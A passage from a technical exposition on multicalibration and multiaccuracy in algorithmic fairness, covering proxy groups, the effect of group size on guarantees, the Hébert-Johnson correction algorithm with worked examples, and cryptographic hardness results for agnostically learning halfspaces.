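Some groups are close to a halfspace without being an exact combination of a few. Suppose a halfspace h agrees with g on most people. If we replace g with h in the formula for the error, only the people on whom they disagree make a difference, and each of them contributes at most |y − p(x)|, which is never more than 1. Hence

err(g) ≤ err(h) + E[ |g(x) − h(x)| · |y − p(x)| ] ≤ α + Pr[g ≠ h].

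This bound is most useful when a protected attribute is missing from the features, which is common. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, except for mortgages, generally bars them from recording an applicant's race. Regulators have instead inferred race from surnames and addresses. A rule that guesses group membership from other information in this way is a proxy for the group. If some halfspace over the available features is a good proxy, calibration on all halfspaces covers it, even if nobody knows which halfspace it is. Estimating how often the proxy is wrong still requires some data with the attribute recorded.

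*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for any proxy, and also proves a sharper version. If e is the proxy's error rate and M is the predictor's mean squared error, the added term is the smaller of e and √(M·e). The square root is smaller when M is less than e. For example, with e = 0.1 and M = 0.025, the added term falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

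They tested the bound on three datasets by hiding an attribute, learning proxies for the groups that depended on it, and multicalibrating on the proxies. The table gives the upper bound on the error for the worst true group, with a decision tree as the base model.

| Dataset | Hidden attributes | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ACS Public Coverage | sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
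| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Calibrating on proxies lowered the worst-case error considerably. But for logistic regression and a neural network on the X-rays, the bounds were already 0.11 and 0.12, and further correction made little difference. Both predictors had an error of only about 0.03 on the proxy groups, so most of each bound came from errors in the proxies.

The bounds are less informative for small groups. The error on a group can never exceed the group's share of the population, because people outside it contribute nothing. The bound for a proxy therefore adds information only if α plus the proxy's error rate is below that share. On ACS Income, the proxy for Black women had an error rate of 0.027, but Black women make up only about 2.2% of the dataset by Hansen and colleagues' count. A proxy that classified nobody as a Black woman would be wrong less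 often. The same is true of multiracial people, with a proxy error rate of 0.047 and a share of 4.2%. The proxy for white women was more informative, with an error rate of 0.122 for a group that makes up 28.5% of the population, but with α = 0.01 the simple bound still allows an average error of 0.46 within the group.

Proxies work better when the features reveal the attribute more clearly. On the X-rays, the proxy for women was wrong for only 2.7% of patients. In the public coverage data, a column recording whether a person had given birth in the past year helped identify women. But Bharti and colleagues' proxies did not have to be halfspaces, so the best halfspace could be less accurate.

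When the features carry little information about an attribute, no method can guarantee calibration on it for every possible outcome. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for calibrated predictors. For example, suppose half the population belongs to a group, the features are unrelated to membership, and the outcome is membership itself. The best available predictor gives everyone a probability of 1/2. It is calibrated on every halfspace over the features, since half the people in each have the outcome. But every member of the group has outcome 1 and a residual of 0.5, so the error on that group is 0.25.

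The error on a proxy group is not a reliable estimate of the error on the true group. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to car insurance premiums by postal area. Replacing reported race with inferred race mixed the groups together, which tended to shrink the estimated differences between them. The mistakes also varied with an area's racial composition and wealth and were correlated with prices, so some estimated differences grew instead. High overall accuracy did not prevent either problem. The bound α + Pr[g ≠ h] still holds in such cases because it allows for the worst possible residual on everyone the proxy misclassifies, which is also why it is often so loose.

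Other fairness standards have similar trouble with proxies. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) studies demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. In its example, estimating the attribute and then correcting the predictions as if the estimate were true left the original gap between the groups in place.

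### How group size weakens the guarantee

Dividing each of these bounds by the group's share of the population, γ, bounds the average error within the group. For a halfspace, the resulting bound is α/γ, which is uninformative for any group whose share is α or less because it is at least 1.

Here is what α = 0.01 would guarantee for some of the groups in Hansen and colleagues' experiments:

| Group | Dataset | Share | Bound on err(g) | Bound within the group |
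|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | ACS Income | 47.2% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Aged 30 to 39 | Bank Marketing | 38.4% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Asian | ACS Income | 16.7% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Aged 65 to 79 | MEPS | 8.8% | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Black women | ACS Income | 2.2% | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Married, over 60 | Credit Default | 0.75% | 0.01 | none |
| American Indian | ACS Income | 0.66% | 0.01 | none |

The uncorrected neural network on ACS Income had a worst-group error of 0.058. To guarantee even that level for American Indians, α would have to be below about 0.0004, though the comparison is rough because 0.058 is a smoothed error. A group's size therefore matters much more than whether it is a halfspace or a difference of two halfspaces.

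These are worst cases. The error within a small group comes close to the bound only if the group's total error is almost as large as that of the worst halfspace in the class. The definition allows this, but the group's total error will often be much smaller. Kearns and colleagues also weight unfairness by group size, and they note that this lets an algorithm ignore sufficiently small groups. They consider some such allowance necessary because no finite sample is enough to determine what happens in arbitrarily small groups. Because weighting by size can hide large errors in small groups, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* also reports a measure that divides each group's error by its share before taking the worst.

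The definition that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use avoids the division by setting a minimum share γ and requiring an error of at most α within every group at least that large. Their algorithm must then estimate averages over the population to within roughly α·γ, which is 0.00025 when α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005. Covering smaller groups therefore requires more data, but the error bound within each covered group remains α.

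### Protected attributes alone or all features

Researchers have chosen different features for defining halfspaces. Kearns and colleagues define their groups over protected attributes only, and use halfspaces over 18 of them in their experiments. Their auditing method does not require knowing what other information the classifier uses. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow rules over all the features.

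The choice of class doesn't change the bound for a group such as Black women, because the group is a halfspace in both classes and so has an error of at most α. The larger class only makes a given α harder to reach, since it contains more halfspaces on which the predictor could be wrong and training requires more data.

The extra features matter for people whom the list of protected groups leaves out. The lender in the earlier example gives every member of a community S the same low probability of repaying. Halfspaces over protected attributes cannot separate creditworthy members of S from others with the same protected attributes. If the features also include a marker for a good repayment record, the members of S with that marker form a halfspace, and the lender can no longer treat them as average members of S. The class also needs all the features if a named group depends on an unprotected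 feature, as with bank clients under 30 who have a housing loan, or if we hope to capture a missing attribute through a linear proxy.

The law may also restrict the choice of class. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) shows that an insurance premium that is multicalibrated on a sensitive feature must generally depend on that feature. Insurers in the European Union may not price by gender, so they could not use gender in the correction. They could use halfspaces over the permitted features, but then men and women would have only the weaker guarantee for approximated groups. Singling out people by sensitive attributes is illegal in some settings, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see avoiding it as an advantage of general classes, but such a class may not contain the groups one set out to protect.

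When the relevant attributes are available, a small enough error over halfspaces guarantees a small error on the named groups. But calibrating directly on the named groups to the same α gives them the same bound, or a better one for age bands, so this guarantee is no reason to expect halfspaces to do better on those groups. Which does better in practice depends on how small an α a procedure can reach with limited data and an imperfect search.

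## The procedure: finding a miscalibrated halfspace is a learning problem

Reaching a small error over all halfspaces requires a procedure that finds the halfspaces on which a predictor is miscalibrated and corrects it there. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave such a procedure when they introduced multicalibration, and Hansen and colleagues call it the "original algorithm" in their experiments. Finding the miscalibrated halfspaces is an agnostic learning problem. Other methods cannot avoid this problem, and researchers have recently shown that it also arises for goals weaker than multicalibration.

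### The loop

The algorithm takes a target error α, an interval width λ and a smallest group share γ. It has five steps:

1. Give everyone a starting prediction, either 1/2 or the output of an existing model.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ, and treat people whose predictions fall in the same interval as one level set.
3. For each level set and each group, take the people who belong to both and compare their average prediction with their average outcome. Skip any combination that contains less than a fraction αλ of the group.
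4. If the two averages differ by more than α, add the difference to those people's predictions, cutting off results below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no combination needs correcting. Then give everyone in a level set the average prediction for that level set.

There are 1/λ intervals, so together the skipped combinations hold less than a fraction α of the group, which the definition allows us to set aside. The averaging in step 5 moves each prediction by at most λ, so the final predictor is calibrated to within α + λ on every group.

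The program stores the corrections in order, so the result also works for people outside the sample. For a new patient, it starts from the initial prediction and goes down the list, applying each correction if the patient's current prediction is in that correction's interval and the patient belongs to its group. With halfspaces, checking membership takes one weighted sum.

### One correction

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 receive a prediction of 0.3, and 300 of those 1,000 have the outcome. The level set is calibrated as a whole, but some halfspace contains 400 of the 1,000, and 160 of those 400 have the outcome.

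| | People | With the outcome | Rate | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the halfspace | 400 | 160 | 0.40 | +40 |
| Outside it | 600 | 140 | 0.23 | −40 |
| Whole level set | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0 |

The residual is 0.7 for a person with the outcome and −0.3 for a person without it. The residuals inside the halfspace therefore sum to 160 × 0.7 − 240 × 0.3 = 40, an average of 0.1 over the 400 people, so the algorithm raises their prediction from 0.3 to 0.4.

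The correction also makes the predictor more accurate. The squared errors of the 400 people add up to 160 × 0.49 + 240 × 0.09 = 100 before the correction and 160 × 0.36 + 240 × 0.16 = 96 after it. The mean squared error over the population of 10,000 therefore falls by 0.0004.

But the correction also affects the calibration of other groups. The 600 people outside the halfspace still have a prediction of 0.3, although only 23% of them have the outcome, so the level set is no longer calibrated even as a whole. The 400 people inside join everyone who already had a prediction of 0.4, which may make some group there miscalibrated. Since each correction can undo earlier ones, it is not obvious that the loop ends.

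### Why the loop ends

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it ends by following the squared error. Suppose the algorithm corrects n people who share the prediction v and have an average residual of δ. Their total squared error falls by

Σ (y − v)² − Σ (y − v − δ)² = 2δ · Σ (y − v) − nδ² = 2δ · nδ − nδ² = nδ².

In the example this is 400 × 0.01 = 4, as before. Nobody else's prediction changes, so the total for the whole population falls by the same amount, no matter how many groups the correction affects.

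The mean squared error is between 0 and 1, so if every correction lowered it by 0.0004, there could be at most 1/0.0004 = 2,500 corrections. A predictor that starts by giving everyone 1/2 has a mean squared error of exactly 0.25, which would reduce the limit to 625.

Later corrections may reduce the error by less, but step 4 sets a minimum. The algorithm only corrects combinations that contain at least a share αλγ of the population. Because it works with estimates, it may correct a gap smaller than α, but never one smaller than α/2. Allowing for estimation error, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least α³λγ/16, so there are at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections. For α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this is 3.2 million. That many would occur only if every correction reduced the error by just the minimum, and the correction in the example reduces it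 by over a thousand times that amount.

The same reasoning shows that multicalibration need not make a good model less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if the corrected predictor is also calibrated on each level set of the original model, its mean squared error is at most the original's plus 4α + λ, minus the mean squared change in the predictions, so large changes reduce the error. Without this calibration, the theorem does not rule out barely informative predictors like those in Hansen and colleagues' experiments, where the algorithm probably often started from 1/2 instead of a base model.

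### The search as weighted classification

Step 3 is easy to carry out for a list of groups, and its cost grows in proportion to the length of the list. For halfspaces, the program must instead find the weights and threshold that maximise

Σ (y − v) · c(x)

over the people in a level set, where c(x) is 1 inside the halfspace and 0 outside. This amounts to training a classifier. People with the outcome add 1 − v to the sum if the halfspace includes them, and people without it subtract v. The ideal rule would include everyone with the outcome and nobody else, and any other rule loses 1 − v for each person it wrongly leaves out and v for each person it wrongly includes.

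In the example, the 300 people with the outcome have a weight of 0.7 each, or 210 in total. The 700 people without it have a weight of 0.3 each, also 210. The halfspace leaves out 140 people with the outcome, which adds 98 to its weighted error, and includes 240 without it, which adds 72. The weighted error is 170, and the sum of 40 equals 210 − 170, so maximising the sum is the same as minimising the weighted error.

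A rule that includes everyone, or nobody, has a weighted error of 210 out of 420, or 50%. The halfspace has an error of 40.5%. So in a level set that is calibrated as a whole, a halfspace is miscalibrated exactly when its error is below or above 50%. If the error is above 50%, the predictions inside the halfspace are too high, and running the search again with the labels reversed can find it.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) describes the same quantity as a covariance between group membership and outcome within a level set. In the example, 16% of the level set are in the halfspace and have the outcome. If membership and outcome were unrelated, the figure would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. The difference, 0.04, is the sum of 40 divided by the 1,000 people. The paper points out that some older boosting algorithms, which combine many weak classifiers into an accurate one, split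 the population by this covariance. When these algorithms can find no further split, their predictor is multicalibrated, although they were not designed for that purpose.

Kearns and colleagues use a general form of the task called cost-sensitive classification. Each person has one cost if the rule includes them and another if it leaves them out, and the learner looks for the rule with the lowest total cost. Adding the same amount to both of a person's costs doesn't change which rule is best, so one can always make the costs non-negative. This problem is as hard as agnostic learning, up to polynomial factors.

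### A weak learner is enough

A weak agnostic learner is enough for the loop to make progress. Whenever a member of the class has correlation above ρ, the learner returns some function with correlation above τ. It does not have to find the best halfspace. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use such a learner as follows.

For each level set, the procedure first corrects any error in the level set as a whole. It then labels each person in the level set with half their residual and everyone else in the population with 0. The zeros confine the search to one level set without changing the distribution of features, so the learner only has to work for the data's actual distribution. The procedure runs the learner once on these labels and once with their signs reversed.

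The learner returns a function h with values between −1 and +1. This function need not be a halfspace, so there may be no group to correct. The algorithm instead changes each prediction in the level set by a small multiple of h(x). If r is the average of h(x) times the residual over the whole population, a change of r · h(x) lowers the mean squared error by at least 2r² − r² = r², so the error falls whenever h has some correlation with the residuals.

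In the example, let h be +1 for the 400 people inside the halfspace and −1 for the 600 outside. The sum of h times the residual is 40 + 40 = 80, so the best multiple of h is 80/1,000 = 0.08. Adding 0.08h changes the predictions to 0.38 inside and 0.22 outside, compared with observed rates of 0.40 and 0.23. This reduces the mean squared error by 0.0064, while the earlier method of correcting the two parts separately reduces it by 0.0067.

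Their theorem assumes a weak agnostic learner for the class that runs in time T, with

ρ ≤ α²λγ/2

and with τ equal to some fixed power of ρ. Then one can multicalibrate over every group in the class with a share of at least γ, in time T multiplied by a polynomial in 1/α, 1/λ and 1/γ. The number of groups no longer matters, except through the time the learner takes.

This weak learner is harder to build than its name suggests. For α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, ρ can be at most 0.000025. In a population of 10,000, the smallest combination that the algorithm must check then contains only five people, and the learner has to detect their residuals among thousands of zeros. The halfspace in the example has a correlation of 0.004 with the labels, which is 160 times that maximum.

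A learner that detects only correlations above some threshold ρ may not be good enough. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that boosting can turn such a weak learner into one that comes within about ρ of the best rule in the class. Weak and ordinary agnostic learning are therefore equally powerful if ρ can be made arbitrarily small, but boosting doesn't reduce ρ. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the paper constructs a class that can be learned efficiently when the best correlation is slightly above a chosen level, but not when it is at that level. It also shows that, for this class, such a learner cannot bring even the multiaccuracy error much below half the chosen level. The class is artificial, and halfspaces may behave better. But there is no general method for turning a search that finds only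 badly miscalibrated halfspaces into one that also finds mildly miscalibrated ones.

### Multicalibration also gives a learner

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to turn any multicalibration algorithm into a weak agnostic learner, so no algorithm can multicalibrate without solving a learning problem.

Suppose the labels lie between −1 and +1, and some group in the class has correlation above ρ with them. If the group is smaller than γ, or if the labels are unbalanced, a constant guess already has some correlation with the labels. Otherwise, the labels inside the group must average well away from zero. In this case, the learner treats the labels as outcomes, learns a multicalibrated predictor of them, and returns the sign of each prediction. Calibration within the group forces many of the predictions there away from zero, and calibration over the whole population ensures that points with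 a positive prediction have a positive average label. The signs therefore correlate with the labels.

The resulting learner works for any

τ ≤ min(ρ − 2γ, ρ/4 − 4α).

With ρ = 0.2, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, τ can be as large as 0.01. So if some group, used as a rule, gets more than 60% of the labels right, the learner finds a rule that gets at least about 50.5% right. This is a modest result given how much is required of the predictor, but it is enough to extend hardness proofs to multicalibration. Such proofs exist for halfspaces, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee multicalibration over halfspaces on all data.

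Gopalan and colleagues obtained a much stronger learner from the same kind of predictor. They showed that simple adjustments to a multicalibrated predictor's outputs make it nearly as good as the best rule in the class for almost any convex loss. For yes-or-no decisions, the adjustment is to answer "yes" when the prediction is above 1/2, so a predictor that is multicalibrated over halfspaces gives a classifier about as accurate as the best halfspace.

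### Checking is as hard as learning

Kearns and colleagues found a similar equivalence for auditing, the apparently easier task of checking a finished classifier for unfairness. They studied statistical parity, which requires a classifier to accept every group at about the same rate. They measured unfairness towards a group as the group's share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate.

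Suppose a lender accepts half of all applicants, but accepts 60% of a group that makes up 40% of them. The unfairness is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If we guess that the lender accepts everyone in the group and rejects everyone else, we are right about 58% of all applicants (24% in the group and 34% outside it). An unfairly treated group therefore gives a better-than-chance rule for predicting the lender's decisions, and any such rule reveals an unfairly treated group.

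Kearns and colleagues prove both directions for classifiers that accept half the population, with a loss of about a factor of two. For example, suppose a learner finds a rule with nearly 54% accuracy whenever some rule in the class reaches 54%. It can be used to build an auditor that finds a group with an unfairness of nearly 0.02 whenever some group has at least 0.04. The learner must return a member of the class because the auditor has to identify the group. The same result holds for false positive rates, which are measured only on people without the outcome.

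The theorem is about unfairness, but a simple case connects it to calibration. Suppose half the population has the outcome and a predictor gives everyone 1/2. Its error on a group is the group's share of the population times the gap between the group's outcome rate and 1/2. This is the unfairness measure above, with outcomes in place of the lender's decisions. Deciding whether even this trivial predictor is calibrated on all halfspaces is therefore as hard as weak agnostic learning of halfspaces. If an audit finds no miscalibrated halfspace, there may be none, or the search may have failed.

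The equivalence holds separately for each distribution of data, so an ordinary learning method that solves the learning problem on a particular dataset can also audit that dataset. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues relied on this when they used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration and might avoid the need for a learner. It lets the loop correct a whole group at once instead of one level set at a time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the number of corrections then drops from the order of 1/(α⁴γ) to 1/(α²γ), a hundredfold reduction for α = 0.1.

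Multiaccuracy is easy to achieve over some classes. Logistic regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with every feature it uses, and hence with every weighted sum of those features. But membership in a halfspace depends on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold, and the residuals can still be correlated with membership. Covering all halfspaces with logistic regression would require a separate feature for each one.

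A multiaccurate predictor can be remarkably uninformative. Take three independent yes-or-no attributes, A, B and C, each of which half the population has. The outcome is 1 for people with at least two of them. The class contains only halfspaces over A and B, and the predictor treats C the wrong way round:

| Attributes | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 |
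| Only one of A and B, with C | 1 | 0 |
| Only one of A and B, without C | 0 | 1 |

The errors in the last two rows cancel, so the average prediction equals the average outcome in every group over A and B, and the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate. But it is right for exactly half the population. The outcome rate is one half both among people with prediction 1 and among people with prediction 0, so no adjustment of its outputs can be right more than half the time, even though the rule "has attribute A" is right 75% of the time.

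Casacuberta and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that a single multiaccurate predictor may be useless as a learner even when some rule in the class has a correlation of 1/2 with the outcomes. If the best rule's correlation is above 1/2, the predictor must be of some use. For example, if the best correlation is 0.8 (90% accuracy), answering "yes" when the prediction exceeds 1/2 gives a correlation of at least 0.6 (80% accuracy).

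They then add one requirement, that the predictor also be calibrated over the population as a whole. The combination, calibrated multiaccuracy, gives a full agnostic learner. Write both rules and labels as −1 or +1, and suppose for simplicity that the predictor meets both conditions exactly. Multiaccuracy means that a rule c has the same correlation with the predictions as with the labels:

E[c(x)(2y − 1)] = E[c(x)(2p(x) − 1)] ≤ E|2p(x) − 1|.

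Because p is calibrated, the last quantity is the correlation we get by answering "yes" whenever p(x) is above 1/2. For example, among people with a prediction of 0.8, "yes" is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, so the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The thresholded predictor therefore does at least as well as every rule in the class.

Calibrating a multiaccurate predictor is not enough to get this combination. In the table, calibration would change every prediction to 1/2, but three quarters of people with attribute A have the outcome, so the predictor would no longer be accurate on them. An algorithm has to keep correcting for both conditions until both hold at once.

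Calibrated multiaccuracy takes far fewer calls to a weak learner than multicalibration. Casacuberta and colleagues give about 1/τ² calls, the same as for multiaccuracy, compared with 1/(α²τ⁴) for multicalibration. Ignoring constants, this is 100 calls instead of a million when α and τ are both 0.1. When the class is simple enough, one can also achieve calibrated multiaccuracy with standard regression and calibration software.

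But this condition is too weak to protect named groups in the way Hansen and colleagues hoped. The predictor with swapped readmission rates in the earlier hospital example satisfies it, yet is miscalibrated within both age groups. Calibrated multiaccuracy also doesn't avoid the learning problem, since it yields an agnostic learner just as multicalibration does.

### Multiaccuracy needs a learner too

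The uninformative predictor in the table does not settle whether multiaccuracy alone is easier to achieve than agnostic learning. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a partial answer by measuring error differently. In its setting, the labels are a corrupted version of some rule in the class, and the aim is to agree with the original rule instead of the labels. Blanc considers guesses that are "yes" with probability p(x), and proves that the predictor p is multiaccurate, up to a factor of two in the error, exactly when these guesses disagree with each rule in the class no more often than the labels do. The predictor in the table passes this test, since its guesses match attribute A for 75% of people, as the outcomes do. But the test does not help with predicting the outcomes themselves.

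*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, November 2026) completes the proof that, for outcomes, multiaccuracy and agnostic learning are equally hard up to polynomial factors. It assumes a multiaccuracy oracle, a subroutine that returns a multiaccurate predictor for any labels it is given, and proves that O(1/ε⁵) calls to an oracle with error of order ε² are enough to learn to within ε of the best rule in the class. It was already known that O(1/ε²) calls to an agnostic learner with error of order ε give a multiaccurate predictor. For ε = 0.1, the two call counts are about 100,000 and 100, ignoring constants.

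The paper's guiding example shows why one call is not enough and why more calls help. Each person has n independent attributes, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the label is the last attribute. The class contains the symmetric functions, which depend only on how many attributes are +1. If the oracle returns the first attribute as its prediction, it meets its requirement exactly, because every symmetric function has the same correlation with the first attribute as with the last. But the two attributes are independent, so the prediction is a random guess with mean squared error 2. On later calls, the oracle could return the second attribute, then the third, and so on.

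Averaging these answers removes much of the noise. The average of t different attributes has a mean squared error of 1 + 1/t, so ten calls bring it down to 1.1. The best symmetric function achieves 1 − 1/n. Averaging is good enough for squared error, but not for yes-or-no decisions, because no average of the first n − 1 attributes has any correlation with the label. The majority of all n attributes has a correlation of about 0.08 for n = 101, or 54% accuracy. The learner must therefore find a way to get the last attribute from the oracle.

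It does this by making each request depend on the earlier answers. The new predictor must be multiaccurate within every level set of a weighted average of the previous ones. Suppose that average covers the first n − 1 attributes equally. Within a fine enough level set, the total of those attributes is fixed, so the total of all n attributes determines the last one. A symmetric function can then detect the label, so a multiaccurate answer has to reflect it.

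The oracle works only for the original distribution of features, so the learner can't run it on just the people in one level set. It keeps the true labels inside the level set and replaces the labels outside with random ones drawn from the oracle's previous answer. It repeats this and averages the answers. The contributions from outside the level set mostly cancel from one call to the next, and after T calls they add an error of about 1/T. To reach the accuracy the proof needs, each level set takes about 1/ε² calls. With about 1/ε level sets in each of the algorithm's 1/ε² rounds, the total is about 1/ε⁵ calls.

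The same method leads directly to multicalibration. It produces a predictor that is multiaccurate within level sets using O(1/ε³) requests, whereas building an agnostic learner first and then running an existing multicalibration algorithm would take O(1/ε⁸). Multiaccuracy, calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration can therefore require very different numbers of requests. But over a class that is hard to learn agnostically, none of them has an efficient algorithm that always works.

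This conclusion assumes that the oracle must handle every possible set of labels, including the artificial ones the learner creates. A hospital's search only has to work on its own patients' outcomes, which may be much easier to learn from than the worst case.

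## Why no fast learner for halfspaces can be guaranteed

Each round of multicalibration over halfspaces needs a rule that correlates with the predictor's residuals whenever some halfspace does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can find such rules on all data in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, d. The problem is easier if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, but the running time still grows very fast as the required accuracy increases.

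### Separable data and arbitrary labels

Suppose some halfspace labels everyone in a sample correctly, with +1 inside and −1 outside. To find such a halfspace, a learner looks for weights w and a threshold t such that

w·x − t ≥ 1 for everyone with label +1, and
w·x − t ≤ −1 for everyone with label −1,

where w·x is the weighted sum of person x's features. Each person adds one linear inequality, and linear programming, a standard method for such systems, finds a solution in polynomial time.

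If no halfspace fits everyone, the system has no solution, and the learner must choose whom to mislabel. When the best halfspace mislabels 100 of 1,000 people, there are about 10^140 ways to choose the 100. Fitting residuals is usually this harder problem. In the previous section's worked example, the miscalibrated halfspace had a weighted error of 40.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of those choices do not correspond to any halfspace, which helps when there are few features. With two features, a line can divide 1,000 points in at most about a million ways, so a computer can try them all. With 20 features, the limit rises to about 10^42. The hardness results concern this growth with the number of features, and an exhaustive search is still possible for halfspaces over only two or three.

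A very small error is also manageable. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) reports that the best efficient algorithms beat guessing when the best halfspace's error is at most about log(d)/d, where d is the number of features. For 1,000 features, this is about 0.7%, ignoring constants.

### Hardness for arbitrary features

Most of the hardness proofs below use the same argument, which involves two kinds of sample. In one, some halfspace gets most of the labels right, and in the other, the labels are coin flips. If an efficient learner could reliably beat guessing on the first kind, we could tell the two apart by running it on half of a sample and testing its rule on the other half. No rule can predict fresh coin flips, so a score clearly above 50% would show that the labels were not coin flips. So if no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart,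 no such learner exists.

The argument holds whatever kind of rule the learner returns. This matters for multicalibration because the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can use any function that correlates with the residuals. A theorem about learners that must return a halfspace would not rule out a fast learner that returns some other useful function.

Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved two hardness results in 2006, which Daniely summarises. One was strong but covered only learners that return a halfspace. The other covered all learners but did not rule out a fast learner with 1.001 times the best halfspace's error. Daniely ruled out even fast weak learning, whatever kind of rule the learner returns, and Tiegel then proved much the same result from a better-understood assumption.

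| Theorem | Assumption | What no efficient learner can guarantee | Rules allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | NP-hard problems take much more than polynomial time | clearly beating guessing, even if some halfspace is almost always right | halfspaces only |
| Feldman and colleagues | the Ajtai-Dwork encryption scheme is secure | coming within any chosen ε of the best halfspace | any |
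| Daniely | random K-XOR formulas are hard to recognise | an error below 1/2 by even 1/d^c, for any fixed c, when the best halfspace has a small constant error | any |
| Tiegel | lattice problems are hard in the worst case | the same, when the best halfspace's error shrinks towards 0 as d grows | any |

A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on yes-or-no variables, each requiring that an odd number, or an even number, of K particular variables be true. In a long random formula, no assignment satisfies much more than half of the constraints. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell random formulas from ones in which some assignment satisfies all but a small fraction of the constraints. If an assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations) finds it, but the method fails if even a few constraints are violated. Similarly,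 a halfspace that fits the data perfectly is easy to find, but finding a good fit is apparently hard when even the best halfspace makes some errors.

Daniely's theorem holds even when every feature has only two values, as many attributes in fairness data do. It also holds when the best halfspace classifies nearly everyone correctly and by a comfortable margin, so the difficulty doesn't come from borderline cases. Daniely also proves hardness, without any assumption, for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, such as the average product of a label and a feature. Most known learning algorithms have a version that works this way.

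The weak point is the assumption about random formulas. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had earlier used a more speculative assumption of this type, and Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted it about a year later.

Tiegel's assumption concerns lattices. A lattice is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, like the corners in an endless grid of slanted boxes. Tiegel assumes that estimating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor, or a related problem, takes nearly exponential time on the hardest lattices. An efficient learner for halfspaces would give a faster algorithm for every lattice, including the hardest ones. Because the assumption is only about the hardest lattices, it is safer than assuming that typical random instances are hard.

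The theorem rules out running times up to about d^((log d)^c), for a constant c between 0 and 1, which is only slightly more than polynomial. It does not rule out a learner that takes somewhat longer.

### From Learning With Errors to a hidden halfspace

The link between lattices and halfspaces is a problem called Learning With Errors, which Regev introduced in 2005. Someone chooses a secret vector s of whole numbers and publishes many pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and

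y = x·s + a small random error (mod q).

"Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. For example, if q = 17, s = (3, 5) and x = (4, 2), then x·s = 12 + 10 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5, and an error of +1 gives y = 6. The task is to tell pairs generated this way from pairs in which y is random and unrelated to x.

Gaussian elimination would recover s from a few pairs if there were no errors, but it combines many equations, and the errors add up until it can no longer recover s. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems, and Peikert later proved a version for ordinary computers.

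Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) turned this into a problem about halfspaces in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*. They used a version in which x is Gaussian and s is a hidden direction, so x·s is a person's position along that direction. The number y is that position plus a small error, modulo some length T. They labeled each person +1 if y is in the lower half of the range from 0 to T, and −1 otherwise.

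The labels now form parallel stripes, each T/2 wide, that alternate between +1 and −1 along the hidden direction. Anyone who knew s could predict almost every label. If y were random instead, the labels would be coin flips. Distinguishing these two cases is therefore as hard as Learning With Errors.

A single halfspace cannot match the stripes, but it can do slightly better than guessing. One example is the halfspace x·s ≥ 0, whose boundary passes through the centre of the population. On its positive side, the labels alternate from stripe to stripe, starting with +1 nearest the centre. A Gaussian population thins out away from the centre, so each +1 stripe contains slightly more people than the −1 stripe just beyond it. On the negative side, the stripe nearest the centre is labelled −1, so each −1 stripe contains slightly more people than the +1 stripe just beyond it. If T is 0.2 standard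 deviations, the halfspace labels about 52% of people correctly.

A learner that always comes within one percentage point of the best halfspace would therefore be right at least 51% of the time on these stripes. On coin-flip labels it would be right 50% of the time, so its accuracy on enough fresh examples would distinguish the two cases. Narrower stripes give the halfspace a smaller advantage, so only a more accurate learner would detect them.

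For arbitrary features, Tiegel needed a halfspace that is almost always right, not one that is right 52% of the time. The proof starts from thin layers with gaps between them and uses a polynomial that changes sign in each gap. A polynomial is a weighted sum of products of features, so it becomes a halfspace if we add those products to the data as new features. For example, people aged 30 to 39 are not a halfspace over age in whole years, but they are one over age and age², because they are exactly the people with

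69 · age − age² ≥ 1170.

The polynomial mislabels very few people, all of them in the outermost layers. But the added products are not Gaussian, so this construction does not apply to data with Gaussian features.

### Upper and lower bounds for Gaussian features

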